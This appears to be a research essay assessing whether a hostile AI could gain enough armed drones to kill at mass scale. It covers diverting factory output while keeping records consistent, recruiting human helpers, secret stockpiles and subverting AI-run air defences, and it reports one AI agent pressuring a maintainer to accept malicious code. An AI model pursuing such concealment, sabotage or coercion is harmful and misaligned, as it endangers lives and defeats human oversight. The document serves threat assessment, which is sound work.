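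A hostile AI wouldn't need an industrial explosion to build a lot of drones. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock at the end of 2027 could raise world production from about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025 to 100–200 million a year by the end of 2030, using human workers. They call 300–500 million ambitious but physically plausible. Their starting figures may be a little low, since Ukraine's expected output and Russia's planned FPV drones for 2026 add up to more than 17 million. An AI would need a self-copying robot economy mainly if it wanted to keep going after the human workers were dead or had stopped cooperating.

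Past forecasts are a reason for caution. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* argued in 2018 that automated factories, some of which could help build more factories, would make enormous drone forces affordable. It used a market forecast of 67 million consumer drone sales in 2021. Denain and Rivière's figure for all drones in 2025 is less than a quarter of that.

### Running a country's arms industry openly

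If a government put an AI in charge of arms production, the AI could use the state's resources and authority to sign contracts, direct electricity to factories and call on police to protect them. Its workers and suppliers would have little reason to be suspicious.

Governments would have reasons to allow this. Binder argues that a state with an automated industrial base could produce more of every kind of weapon than a much more populous rival, and that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year would mean four times the production. A country that kept humans in charge of its factories might fear losing the next war, the same fear that pushes armies to automate command.

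An AI that ran only the drone factories would still need a way to control the drones after delivery. Ukraine's factories, for example, hand their drones to soldiers, who store them, charge them and decide when to fly them. The AI might keep control through the drones' software, but military inspectors would have a chance to discover this. Its position would be much stronger if it, or another AI cooperating with it, also ran the warehouses and the command software. A government could lower the risk by never letting one system both run the factories and control the finished drones, and by having people check what the factories make without relying on that system's records.

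If the AI did control the finished drones, it could have a very large force. A country making 10 million drones a year produces about 27,000 a day, and a few months' output would exceed anything a hijacker could realistically gather. Turchin suspected that an early hostile AI would instead use existing military robots because it might not have time to develop its own weapons, though an AI with a secure position in the arms industry would have less reason to hurry.

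### Diverting production unnoticed

An AI that had to hide its force could divert only a small share of the same factories' output. If it took 1 percent of Ukraine's output, it would have 100,000 drones a year. At the estimated 4 to 40 drones per death, these could kill roughly 2,500 to 25,000 people, if the AI could also arm, deliver and launch them all. That would be a terrible attack, but killing 800 million people would require one at least 32,000 times as large.

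Taking a larger share would be riskier, because a factory leaves records that the AI may not control. Suppliers know how many motors they sold, banks know who paid for them, and the army counts what arrives. Most governments also watch explosives more closely than electronics. An AI would have to keep all these records consistent and keep the workers from talking about drones that never reached the front.

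Wartime records are poor enough that some diversion could go unnoticed. Outside estimates of Ukraine's FPV output in 2025 range from about 3 million to 4.5 million, and a shortfall like Britain's doesn't make anyone suspect a hidden drone force. But a factory's managers may know its output much more precisely than outsiders do, and both they and the army have strong reason to look for missing drones, because soldiers die without them. There is no publicly known case of an AI diverting weapons production, which is unsurprising, since no country is known to have let an AI run its arms factories.

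A hidden stockpile would also become less effective over time. Batteries deteriorate in storage, and Ukrainian makers keep changing their drones in response to new Russian jamming. A secret force would miss such improvements unless the AI secretly updated it, and each update would need more parts and more people with access to the drones.

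## Could an AI acquire armed drones in secret?

An AI could probably acquire a few armed drones in secret, since small groups with little money have done it. But a secret force big enough to kill thousands of people would have no known precedent. In Operation Spiderweb, one of the largest covert drone attacks on record, Ukraine used 117 drones after more than 18 months of preparation. Some armed groups have used many more drones over the years, but mostly from territory where they didn't have to hide.

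### How many groups have used armed drones?

ACLED, an organization that collects data on conflicts, counted 469 non-state groups that had used drones in attacks in the previous five years (*What's driving conflict today*, 2025). They include insurgents, militias, gangs and drug cartels, and 58 of them first attacked with drones in 2025. Because a single attack is enough for a group to be counted, the number measures how widely the technology has spread, not how much damage it does.

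*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) lists 1,122 drone attacks by such groups from 2006 to 2023, which killed 494 people and injured 868. Death tolls were available for only 623 of the attacks, which killed an average of 0.79 people each. At least 200 of the deaths came from two attacks on military sites, in Yemen in 2020 and Syria in 2023, in which the attackers also used missiles. Without those two, the average falls to about one death for every two attacks.

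The groups used a single drone in 79 percent of their attacks, though Haugstvedt assumed one drone unless a report mentioned more. The two largest attacks involved 17 and 14 drones, and defenders reportedly stopped every drone.

These groups may have killed fewer people than they could have. They aimed just over half of their attacks at military targets, and Haugstvedt concludes that they weren't generally trying to cause mass casualties. The low average may therefore partly reflect the groups' aims, and a hostile AI might try to cause mass casualties.

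### Three campaigns

Islamic State's drone campaign grew and then declined in less than a year. The group first killed with a drone in October 2016, when it killed two Kurdish soldiers, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. In February 2017 it was using 10 to 15 drones a day against Iraqi forces in Mosul, a US military spokesman said in a report on the aviation site FighterSweep (2017). By late April it was using one or two a day, mainly for surveillance. The same report, reposted by the blog intuitivefred888 (2017), attributes the decline to counter-drone equipment from the United States and its allies. Islamic State was also losing the city, so the equipment probably wasn't the only cause.

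There is no reliable count of the people Islamic State killed with drones. Haugstvedt's data include 494 deaths, but the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, caused 111 of those in one attack. Islamic State's recorded total must therefore be below 400 and is probably far lower.

The Houthis have kept their campaign going much longer, with technical and logistical support from Iran. By the end of 2023 they had carried out 431 attacks, compared with 257 by Islamic State. Their targets included airports, energy facilities and ships. Haugstvedt attributes 53.9 percent of the attacks in the dataset to groups with ties to Iran.

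In Colombia, guerrillas and criminal groups have rapidly increased their drone attacks without any publicly identified state supplier. ACLED recorded one attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The ministry says drones killed 20 people and injured 297 in 2025, according to Al Jazeera's *'Hear them before I see them'*.

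The attacks became more frequent in 2026. Zócalo's *Aumentan ataques con drones bomba en Colombia, se registra uno diario* (2026) reports 358 attacks between January and November. The authorities blame most of them on the National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla group active near the Venezuelan border, according to B.T.'s *Guerillagrupper og regering skruer op for angreb i Colombia* (2026). The United Nations' *Attacks with Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS) Carrying Explosive Devices in Colombia* (2026) records 121 attacks in the first five months of the year, which killed 21 people and wounded 145. Civilians made up 32 percent of the people affected.

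| Campaign | Duration | Scale | Deaths | Outside support | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | Main phase from late 2016 to spring 2017 | 10 to 15 drones a day at its peak | Fewer than 400 on record | No known state sponsor | Counter-drone equipment and loss of territory |
| Houthis | Since the late 2010s | 431 attacks by the end of 2023 | No reliable total; 111 in one attack that also used missiles | Iran | Interception |
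| Colombian armed groups | Since 2023 | 358 attacks from January to November 2026 | 20 in 2025; 21 in the first five months of 2026 | No publicly identified state supplier | Little so far |

Since August, Colombia's president has stepped up air strikes on the groups, but the number of drone attacks has risen. The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia's Defences* (2026) reports that the government has promised a $1.9 billion national defence system but still had no contract for it in mid-November. ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026) reports that the groups are adopting new technology faster than the army can build defences.

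### Territory and foreign help

None of these groups had to keep its whole drone programme secret. Islamic State ruled Mosul, the Houthis govern the Yemeni capital, and Colombia's armed groups operate where the state is weak. The geopolitical analysis company Stratfor judged in *Beyond the Buzz* (February 2017) that Islamic State's technique would be hard to repeat outside its core territory. An AI hiding in a peaceful country would have no such territory to operate from.

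Foreign suppliers can make a much bigger difference. In Sudan, where both sides get drones from abroad, drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, according to ACLED figures in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). That is more than five times the deaths Haugstvedt recorded for all non-state groups in 18 years, though the comparison isn't quite fair because one side in Sudan is the national army.

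Foreigners can also provide training. Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026) report in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* that a spokesman for separatists in Mali said Ukrainians had given them a 30-day drone course in 2023. The separatists first used one-way attack drones about ten months later. Ukraine denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region.

Drone attacks also take practice. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the same region, dropped two bombs in its first drone attack in September 2023, and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 it had carried out 187 attacks. An AI might be able to teach its helpers much of what these groups learned from foreigners, but the helpers would still need somewhere to practise.

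### Operation Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers and other military aircraft at airfields deep inside Russia. The Security Service of Ukraine, which ran the operation, says in its account, *June 1, 2025*, that 117 FPV drones destroyed 41 aircraft.

Other estimates of the damage are lower. A senior NATO official said 40 aircraft were damaged, at least 10 to 13 of which were destroyed, according to Meduza's *Ukraine's 'Spiderweb' operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said about half of the 41 were beyond repair. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations noted that Russia admitted damage to several aircraft but disputed the extent. The attack also failed at one of the five bases that the defence intelligence company Janes lists as targets in its *Activity analysis*.

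Even by the NATO official's lower figures, Ukraine destroyed about one aircraft for every 9 to 12 drones. It also kept the preparations secret. Zelenskyy said that one of the bases used to prepare the attack was right next to a regional headquarters of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Zelensky hails Ukraine's 'brilliant operation' to destroy over 40 Russian military aircraft* (2025). Only Ukraine vouches for the base's location, but the FSB clearly failed to stop the operation.

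Spiderweb was effective because its targets were rare and expensive. Used against people, the same 117 drones would kill about 3 to 30 at the estimated wartime rate of 4 to 40 drones per death, though a surprise attack on a crowd might kill more. Ukraine used 117 drones about every 26 minutes in 2025. Killing 1,000 people at the wartime rate would take between 34 and 342 operations of Spiderweb's size.

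### What an AI could do better

An AI could prepare many operations at once, with a copy of itself managing each one. It could also write software that most small groups can't. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a study for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that autonomous navigation requires advanced coding, specialist knowledge and testing facilities. A capable AI would have the first two.

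A hostile AI would also have less reason than an armed group to reveal itself. Islamic State published videos of its drone attacks, and insurgents in Mali do the same, partly because they want recruits and prestige. An AI that wanted neither could stay silent until it attacked.

### Why it would still need people

An AI without robots would need people to handle, store and maintain its drones. It would also need money and buildings, which would have landlords and neighbours. Karnofsky thinks AIs could recruit human allies, but there is no public case of an AI persuading people to assemble or store weapons for it. The closest case involved a much smaller request than looking after a drone. The Mythos 5 agent tried to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, and failed.

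Some helpers might not know what they were working on. Someone who believes the drones are for farming can't reveal the planned attack, but has no reason to keep quiet about anything odd. An innocent explanation becomes much harder to believe once explosives arrive. Helpers who know the truth would have to want the attack, or want the money badly enough to go along with it, and any of them could go to the police.

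An AI would also leave traces that human plotters might avoid by talking in person, because its messages pass through computers, and often through a company that can read them. Anthropic found the Russian freelancers' swarm project this way. Such records help only if somebody understands them in time, and OpenAI took about two months to understand its agents' messages.

The need for secrecy limits the scale of an attack, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose an operation the size of Spiderweb needs 20 helpers, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. An AI that wanted to kill 1,000 people would need at least 34 such operations at the wartime rate, and therefore at least 680 helpers. The chance that none of 680 helpers exposes an operation is about one in a million.

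The AI wouldn't need every operation to stay secret, however. If police learned nothing about the others when they found one, an average of about 23 of the 34 would stay hidden. But police would also have found about 11 similar stockpiles, which would give them good reason to search for more. Running many operations at once is therefore less of an advantage than it first appears, because each one that is discovered can alert police to the rest.

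### Can anyone control cheap drones?

Many experts think governments can no longer keep drones away from people who want to use them as weapons. Paterson and Khalil write that the technology is available to almost anyone with a credit card and a data connection. Justyna Gudzowska, head of the investigative organization The Sentry, told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that "the economics favour the attacker", since a weapon costing a few hundred dollars can threaten aircraft and bases worth millions. Export controls, such as China's limits on drone parts, haven't solved the problem.

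The main reply is that a plot requires more than parts, and that police usually discover large ones. Paterson and Khalil list foiled plots in the United States, Britain, Belgium and Australia, but no deadly drone attack by extremists in any of those countries. In the Australian case, in November 2025, police arrested seven people who had 20 kilograms of explosive material and one drone fitted with a bomb. They also expect domestic extremists to be less capable than armies, although they think the number of violent plots involving drones has risen sharply in five years.

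The public record is a poor guide to how often police detect plots, because it contains mainly the plots they found and the attacks that took place. Nobody knows how many other plots people abandoned, so nobody can calculate a detection rate. Some of the plots police found were also unusually easy to find. In 2011 the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, who planned to fly three drones carrying explosives into the Pentagon and the US Capitol, but his supposed al-Qaeda accomplices were undercover agents.

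Authorities also miss a lot of drone activity. In 2024, about 350 drone intrusions were reported at 100 military sites in the United States, and investigators couldn't identify the operators. Many may have been careless hobbyists, and flying a drone over a base is far easier than hiding an armed fleet. Spiderweb is stronger evidence that a large plot can succeed, though it had the support of a professional intelligence service and a wartime drone industry.

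The lack of deadly attacks suggests that few extremists in these countries are secretly close to carrying one out, because if many were, some would have succeeded by now. It is much weaker evidence about an AI willing to wait, because a stockpile that nobody has found or used would not appear in the record, whether it held ten drones or a thousand. The best reason to doubt that a very large stockpile exists is that many people would have to know about it.

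## How well do defences stop mass drone attacks?

Prepared defenders can stop most long-range attack drones. Israel says it stopped more than 99 percent of Iran's in June 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) reports stopping more than 95 percent in spring 2026, and Ukraine destroyed 75 percent of Russia's in October 2026. Nobody has comparable figures for short-range first-person-view (FPV) drones, but the little evidence available suggests that defenders do worse against them.

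### Long-range drones

Ukraine publishes the most detailed figures on drone interceptions. In October, Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type attack drones and Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of them, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). Ukraine stopped 89 percent of the propeller-driven drones but only 66 percent of a newer, much faster jet-powered type.

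Ukraine did better in the week of November 22–28, when it stopped 77 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones and 91 percent of its other drones, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). On December 6, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rates at 80 percent or more for jet-powered drones and 95 to 100 percent for ordinary Shaheds (Fenbert, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, 2026).

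In October, Russia launched about 37 attack drones for every civilian killed by its long-range weapons, including missiles. About nine of every 37 drones got past the defences.

Israel faced fewer drones than Ukraine. By June 23, 2025, Iran had launched more than 1,000, and the Long War Journal's *Israel sees increasing success against Iranian drones, drone and missile attacks continue* (2025) mentions one that got through, in the town of Beit Shean. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* (2025) puts the interception rate at more than 99 percent. Iran launched an average of about 100 drones a day for ten days, and each had to cross more than 1,000 kilometres of other countries to reach Israel. Ukraine faced twice as many a day in October and has been under attack for years.

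The UAE was Iran's main target in the Gulf during the 2026 war. According to official figures cited in *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test* (Fainberg and Fadlon, 2026), it intercepted 2,256 drones between February 28 and the ceasefire on April 8. The paper adds that wartime censorship makes the reported interception rate hard to verify.

### What counts as an interception?

Estimates of the interception rate for the same attacks can differ widely. Russia launched about 44,000 Shaheds and similar drones in the first ten months of 2025. Ukraine destroyed about 64 percent of them, according to CSIS data reported by Black Country Radio. The monthly figures Anokhin compiled for the same period imply 87 percent, because they include as intercepted every drone that didn't hit anything. The difference is about 10,000 drones, many of which probably flew off course under jamming, broke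 down or were decoys.

Decoys carry little or no explosive and are mainly meant to distract the defenders. In December 2025, 17 percent of all the drones Russia launched hit something, but the rate was 29 percent when Anokhin excluded decoys. Counting decoys also inflates the number of interceptions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) gives a combined total of 7,143 for Shaheds, similar drones and decoys, while the armed forces counted 4,859 Shaheds alone.

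Ukraine's Air Force now tracks how many drones enter and leave each region. Previously, a drone that crossed a region without hitting anything there could drop out of the statistics, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026).

Russia publishes how many Ukrainian drones it says it has destroyed but not how many were launched, so nobody can calculate its interception rate. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports that Russia claimed 15,848 in November 2026, or about 530 a day. Ukraine was launching about 300 long-range drones a day in August, so either its attacks have grown a lot, or Russia is counting smaller drones or exaggerating.

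The UAE at first reported both how many drones it had detected and how many it had shot down. An early bulletin in Gulf News' *UAE air defences destroy 6 ballistic missiles and 125 Iranian drones* gives 1,072 detected and 1,001 intercepted, or 93 percent, with the other 71 falling inside the country. These figures leave out any drones that nobody detected. After March 9 the UAE reported only detections, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, so it isn't clear how officials arrived at the later total of 2,256. CSIS also couldn't tell whether the Gulf states' figures included drones that American forces shot down.

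Intercepting a drone can still leave people dead. Norsk luftvern's *The Gulf's Baptism by Fire* (2026) reports that Gulf defences stopped more than 500 drones in 36 hours, yet six countries suffered deaths, fires or damage to civilian infrastructure. Falling wreckage can hit people or buildings, and a defender's own missile can go astray. After one explosion near Kyiv, officials blamed a Russian drone but witnesses blamed a Ukrainian air-defence rocket, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026).

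### FPV drones

Ukraine's defence ministry says its forces neutralized more than 43,000 "tactical-level" drones in October, but it doesn't say how many Russia launched. If Russia made the 7.3 million FPV drones it reportedly planned for 2026 and used them evenly through the year, it launched about 600,000 a month, and Ukraine stopped about 7 percent of them. The true share could be very different, because Russia may have missed its target, the ministry's category probably includes scout drones, and jammers bring down drones that nobody records. The UK Defence Journal (2026) reported a Ukrainian claim of 260,000 drones neutralized this year, which can't be converted into a reliable share for the same reasons.

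An estimated 20 to 50 percent of FPV drones hit a target, but this doesn't show how well defences work, because the failures include breakdowns and pilots' mistakes as well as drones stopped by defences.

Israel's experience suggests that success against long-range drones doesn't carry over to short-range FPV drones. Israel has hours of warning when Iran launches a Shahed, but a few minutes at most when an FPV drone comes from the next valley. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, used FPV drones to cause most Israeli military deaths in Lebanon between the April 2026 ceasefire and mid-June, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah's Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026). The group reportedly had only about 90 operators in southern Lebanon. The attacks didn't force Israel to withdraw, but they made many of its units move only at night. In November 2026 Israel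 and the United States held a joint trial of 20 anti-drone systems.

### The main defences

Jamming can disrupt both a drone's navigation and its control link. It costs little per drone, and one jammer can affect many at once. In June 2025, the IDF used it to bring down dozens of the more than 1,000 drones that Iran launched (Ynet, *IDF used electronic warfare to bring down dozens of Iranian drones*). Jamming works less well as drones become more autonomous.

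Much of the defence against drones still relies on guns and missiles. According to CSIS, the Gulf states used helicopters, aircraft and short-range ground weapons against drones and generally kept their Patriot missiles for Iran's missiles. Fighter jets can catch fast drones, and Drapatyi said that F-16s accounted for 40 percent of the jet-powered drones Ukraine shot down. The Jerusalem Post reported that a volunteer emergency squad in northern Israel shot down a drone with small arms.

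Interceptor drones chase other drones and ram them or explode beside them. They accounted for about 30 percent of the drones Ukraine destroyed by the end of last winter (Romanenko, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, 2026) and half during an attack on April 30 (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Air Force explains rate of Shahed UAV interception*, 2026). Results vary widely between crews. Of more than 300 Air Force crews, 170 hadn't shot down a single Shahed in a year, while 66 had shot down more than ten each (Sereda, *Of the more than 300 Air Force crews, 170 failed*). Some of the unsuccessful crews may have been in places where few drones came, but buying interceptors isn't enough.

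Directed-energy weapons, which use lasers or microwaves, are attractive against large numbers of drones because each shot costs very little. They have seen little combat, however. Israel says prototype lasers shot down dozens of Hezbollah drones in 2024, but early in the 2026 war it had not yet used its new laser in combat, according to Ynet's *Interceptor production outpacing Iran's missile output, expert says*. In August 2025 the American company Epirus said its microwave weapon had disabled 49 small drones at once in the company's own demonstration.

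Physical barriers, such as nets over roads and metal cages on vehicles, need no warning or operator. Both armies in Ukraine use them, and Israel has put up simple ones in Lebanon and its northern towns. Nobody publishes a success rate for them. In the Small Wars Journal model, FPV drones disabled far fewer of the better-protected vehicles, though jamming and gunfire explain part of that difference. Solid buildings protect people from small drones, but much less from a Shahed.

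Defenders combine these methods because none is enough alone. If three layers each stop 60 percent of the drones that reach them, about 6 percent (0.4³) get through all three. More would get through if the layers shared a weakness, such as dependence on the same radar.

### What does it cost to stop a drone?

The usual complaint is that defenders spend far more than attackers. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, estimated that a Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, according to Middle East Eye. An analysis reposted on Seenthis put the UAE's cost at $500,000 to $1.5 million for each drone it shot down. At those prices, the 2,256 drones that the UAE says it intercepted cost Iran between $45 million and $113 million, and stopping them cost the UAE between $1.1 billion and $3.4 billion. The defender spent at least ten times as much. (The true bill was probably lower, since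 a helicopter's gun is much cheaper than a missile.)

Whether a drone is worth shooting down depends on the damage it could do, not on its price. Iran struck Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex on March 2, and BISI's *The Shahed model* (2026) estimates the lost revenue at $20 billion. That is about six times the highest estimate of the cost of the UAE's whole defence against drones. Even at $1.5 million a shot, a defender could stop 13,000 drones for the same money.

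So the defence was worth paying for, but a country may run out of interceptors before it runs out of money. War on the Rocks notes that American industry can't replace high-end missiles nearly as fast as the war with Iran used them up.

Interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars each in Ukraine, could change this, at least against slower targets. If it took three $3,000 interceptors to stop one Shahed, the defender would spend $9,000, less than half the Shahed's lowest estimated price. That excludes the cost of radars and crews, which the defender has to pay even when there are no attacks.

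### How Ukraine lost its lead and partly regained it

In spring 2026 Ukraine seemed to be winning against Russia's Shahed drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor flights rose by almost 55 percent between February and March. In one week in May Russia launched 2,500 drones, and Ukraine shot down a high proportion of them. Russian launches then fell.

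Russia responded with jet drones, which were faster than most interceptors. It launched about 350 in June, 1,500 in July and 2,800 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*. By late September, a new Ukrainian interceptor had shot down its first jet drones (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*). Manufacturers told the Associated Press that building enough of the new models and training their pilots could take up to six months. In the meantime, Ukraine combined aircraft, gun turrets and interceptors (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour*).

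| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2,730 | About 55 percent | About 1,200 |
| October | About 4,100 | 66 percent | About 1,400 |
| November 22–28 | 1,126 in one week | 77 percent | 255 in one week |

The October launch figure is estimated from the number of drones Ukraine shot down and its reported interception rate. That rate improved between September and October, but more drones got through because Russia launched so many more. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) also covers the week in November. That week's figure would come to about 1,100 a month, so by then the number getting through was falling too.

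The whole cycle took about six months, from the first large attacks in June to Drapatyi's 80 percent figure in December. Fenbert writes that drones and ballistic missiles have made 2026 the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians since 2022. The recovery depended heavily on F-16s, which are a very expensive defence.

Ukraine had some warning, too. Anokhin wrote in January that reports of jet-powered Shaheds were increasing and that these drones were much harder to stop. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate what came next.

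### Do numbers and autonomy favour the attacker?

The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, argues that in a long industrial war an attacker can almost always send more weapons than the defender can afford to stop. October's figures fit that argument. Autonomy strengthens the argument because it makes jamming less effective and removes the need for a separate pilot for each drone.

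Scharre took the other view in 2017, arguing that armies will find countermeasures once they know the threat. Interceptor drones are good evidence for this. UNITED24 Media reports that over four months their success rate against Shaheds doubled while Russia's monthly launches rose by 35 percent. Defenders, like attackers, can mass-produce cheap machines and automate them.

Large attacks don't necessarily overwhelm a defence. In three attacks of more than 500 drones each in December 2025, between 5 and 9 percent of the drones hit something, compared with that month's average of 17 percent. Decoys don't explain all of the difference, since the rate for attack drones alone was also below average. But the hit rate understates what the drones achieved, because Russia used these attacks partly to exhaust the defences so that its missiles would get through.

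Both arguments seem right over different periods. The attacker gains whenever it introduces something new, and the defender catches up if it survives long enough and has the industry to respond. Having that industry is a demanding condition. RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* argues that fast adaptation ultimately depends on engineering ability built up over years. "Cheap once known" describes Ukraine's defence against the old Shahed fairly well, but not yet its defence against jets or FPV drones.

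A campaign long enough to kill hundreds of millions of people would give survivors time to adapt, provided they still had factories and engineers. A hostile AI could therefore face stronger defences in the sixth month than on the first day. But it could also redesign its drones faster than Russia did, though it would still have to build the new ones.

### Surprise and undefended places

All the high interception rates come from defenders who expected an attack. The Gulf states had spent years preparing for Iran, and on the first day of the conflict the UAE stopped 195 of the 209 drones it detected (Binnie, *Iran conflict 2026*, 2026). Russia also had extensive air defences in June 2025, but Operation Spiderweb succeeded because the drones took off from places where nobody was looking for them.

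Even a prepared country can't protect everything. On the second day of the war, 21 drones struck civilian targets in the UAE, according to TradeArabia's *UAE intercepts 165 ballistic missiles* (2026). In August, Russia told companies to buy their own air defences for critical facilities and threatened to take over any company that didn't, according to Altman's *Ukraine Situation Report* (2026). Ukraine lets companies run their own air defences, and its defence ministry says their automated turrets have destroyed more than 60 targets.

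Most of the world's cities have no comparable defences. If 1,000 drones attacked a city defended as well as Israel was in 2025, about ten would get through. At Ukraine's September interception rate against jet-powered drones, 450 would. In a city without defences, only breakdowns and bad aim would reduce the number of hits until people took cover. National interception rates are therefore a poor guide to how many drones would get through if the attacker could choose any crowded place in the world.

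### Defences that depend on AI

Air defences are also starting to use AI. The Associated Press reports that Ukraine uses it with electronic warfare to steer incoming drones into narrow corridors, where interceptors are more likely to catch them. Manufacturers are training AI to guide interceptors during the chase. Crews near Kyiv follow incoming drones on a tablet connected to a central radar system, and the defence minister has discussed joining different missile systems into one network.

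All this should raise the interception rate against a human enemy, but it could be a liability against a hostile AI that had gained access to the shared software or was running it. The AI could weaken the defence without firing a weapon, by leaving some of the incoming drones off the screen. If defenders suspected this, they might ground their interceptors until they had checked them, as Germany did with its Quantum Systems drones, and lose their cheapest defence when they most needed it.

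Air defences can also shoot at the wrong target. On March 1, 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during heavy Iranian fire, according to the Jerusalem Post. Nobody has suggested that a hostile AI was involved, but if one did attack, a few such mistakes could persuade commanders to switch off defences that were working properly.

Crews can keep a manual alternative to automated defences, using their own radar, eyesight and guns. This works best against slow drones. Jet drones leave so little time that defenders have a strong reason to automate more of the response. The same time pressure pushes armies to automate attacks.

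Variety may be a better safeguard, as it can be for drone fleets. The UAE bought its air defences from several countries, including the United States, South Korea, Israel and Russia, and Fainberg and Fadlon consider the difficulty of connecting them a structural weakness. But keeping systems separate would slow coordination and probably lower the interception rate in ordinary wars.

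## How many drones would killing at population scale take?

At the highest estimate of deaths per drone from Ukraine, an attacker would need about 3.2 billion small drones to kill a tenth of humanity. Making that many would take 320 years at the production rate Ukraine expects for 2026. Some researchers have argued for about a decade that cheap autonomous drones could become weapons of mass destruction (WMD), a term that usually means nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This is consistent with the estimate above, because a weapon can kill enough people to count as a WMD and still fall far short of killing hundreds of millions.

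### One person, many weapons

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with help from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the film, a manufacturer advertises tiny drones that find and kill particular people, and unknown attackers then use them in massacres. The manufacturer says $25 million worth of the drones could wipe out half a city, according to an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point by Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms.

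The argument behind the film concerns how many people an attack requires as well as how many weapons. An army that buys twice as many rifles also needs twice as many soldiers to fire them. *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* (Jones, 2021) argues that the harm from autonomous weapons depends only on how many the attacker has, since one person can activate them all. Russell (2022) expected the result to be "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction." He also thought an army would accept a weapon that worked only 80 percent of the time, because it could send three instead of one.

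The institute's 2020 essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* assumed that mass-produced drones would cost $100 each, that delivering them would double the cost, and that half would succeed. That comes to $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. The essay compared this with nuclear weapons, which cost billions to develop, plus tens to hundreds of millions per warhead. At $400 per death, the film's $25 million would buy enough drones to kill 62,500 people, or half of a city of 125,000.

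In *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, Weaver (2017) estimated that each drone would cost about $200, not counting delivery, after an initial investment of $10 million. Weaver, a computer security researcher who also ran a small drone company, called this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Neither figure came from a real production line.

The WMD label covers attacks of very different sizes. Kallenborn argued that armed autonomous swarms deserve it because an attacker could add enough drones to pass any threshold, whether 1,000 casualties or 2,000. He also noted that the US government alone had used 20 different definitions of the term. The institute's essay defines a WMD as a weapon that lets one person directly kill many people without much of an organization behind them. An attack that killed 2,000 people could qualify, but 800 million deaths would be 400,000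 times as many.

In the Future of Life Institute's 2021 podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects*, Kallenborn and Russell disagreed about who could acquire such a force. Kallenborn thought only advanced military powers would remain able to field swarms of a million machines working together on land, at sea and in the air. Russell was more worried about small drones, which he expected to spread as Kalashnikov rifles have; about 75 million of those rifles are in private hands.

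### Scharre's objection

A month after the film's release, Paul Scharre called it "very much science fiction" in an article that his think tank, the Center for a New American Security, summarizes as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that people could build such a drone but disputed four other assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments couldn't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks. He thought chicken wire could stop the drones in the film.

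Russell and three colleagues published a point-by-point reply. As Turchin summarizes it, they argued that countries may have good reasons to build large drone armies, that small drones are hard to defend against, and that terrorists could get hold of many of them. Scharre responded, in a piece introduced on CNAS (2018), that both sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about politics and how institutions would react. Finally, in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted larger and more autonomous attacks by armed groups, but thought they were unlikely to reach the scale of mass destruction.

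Neither side had much evidence. The main recent example was an attack on Russian forces in Syria around the start of 2018. Scharre reported 13 drones, Kallenborn 10 and Turchin 31, though all three seem to have been describing the same attack.

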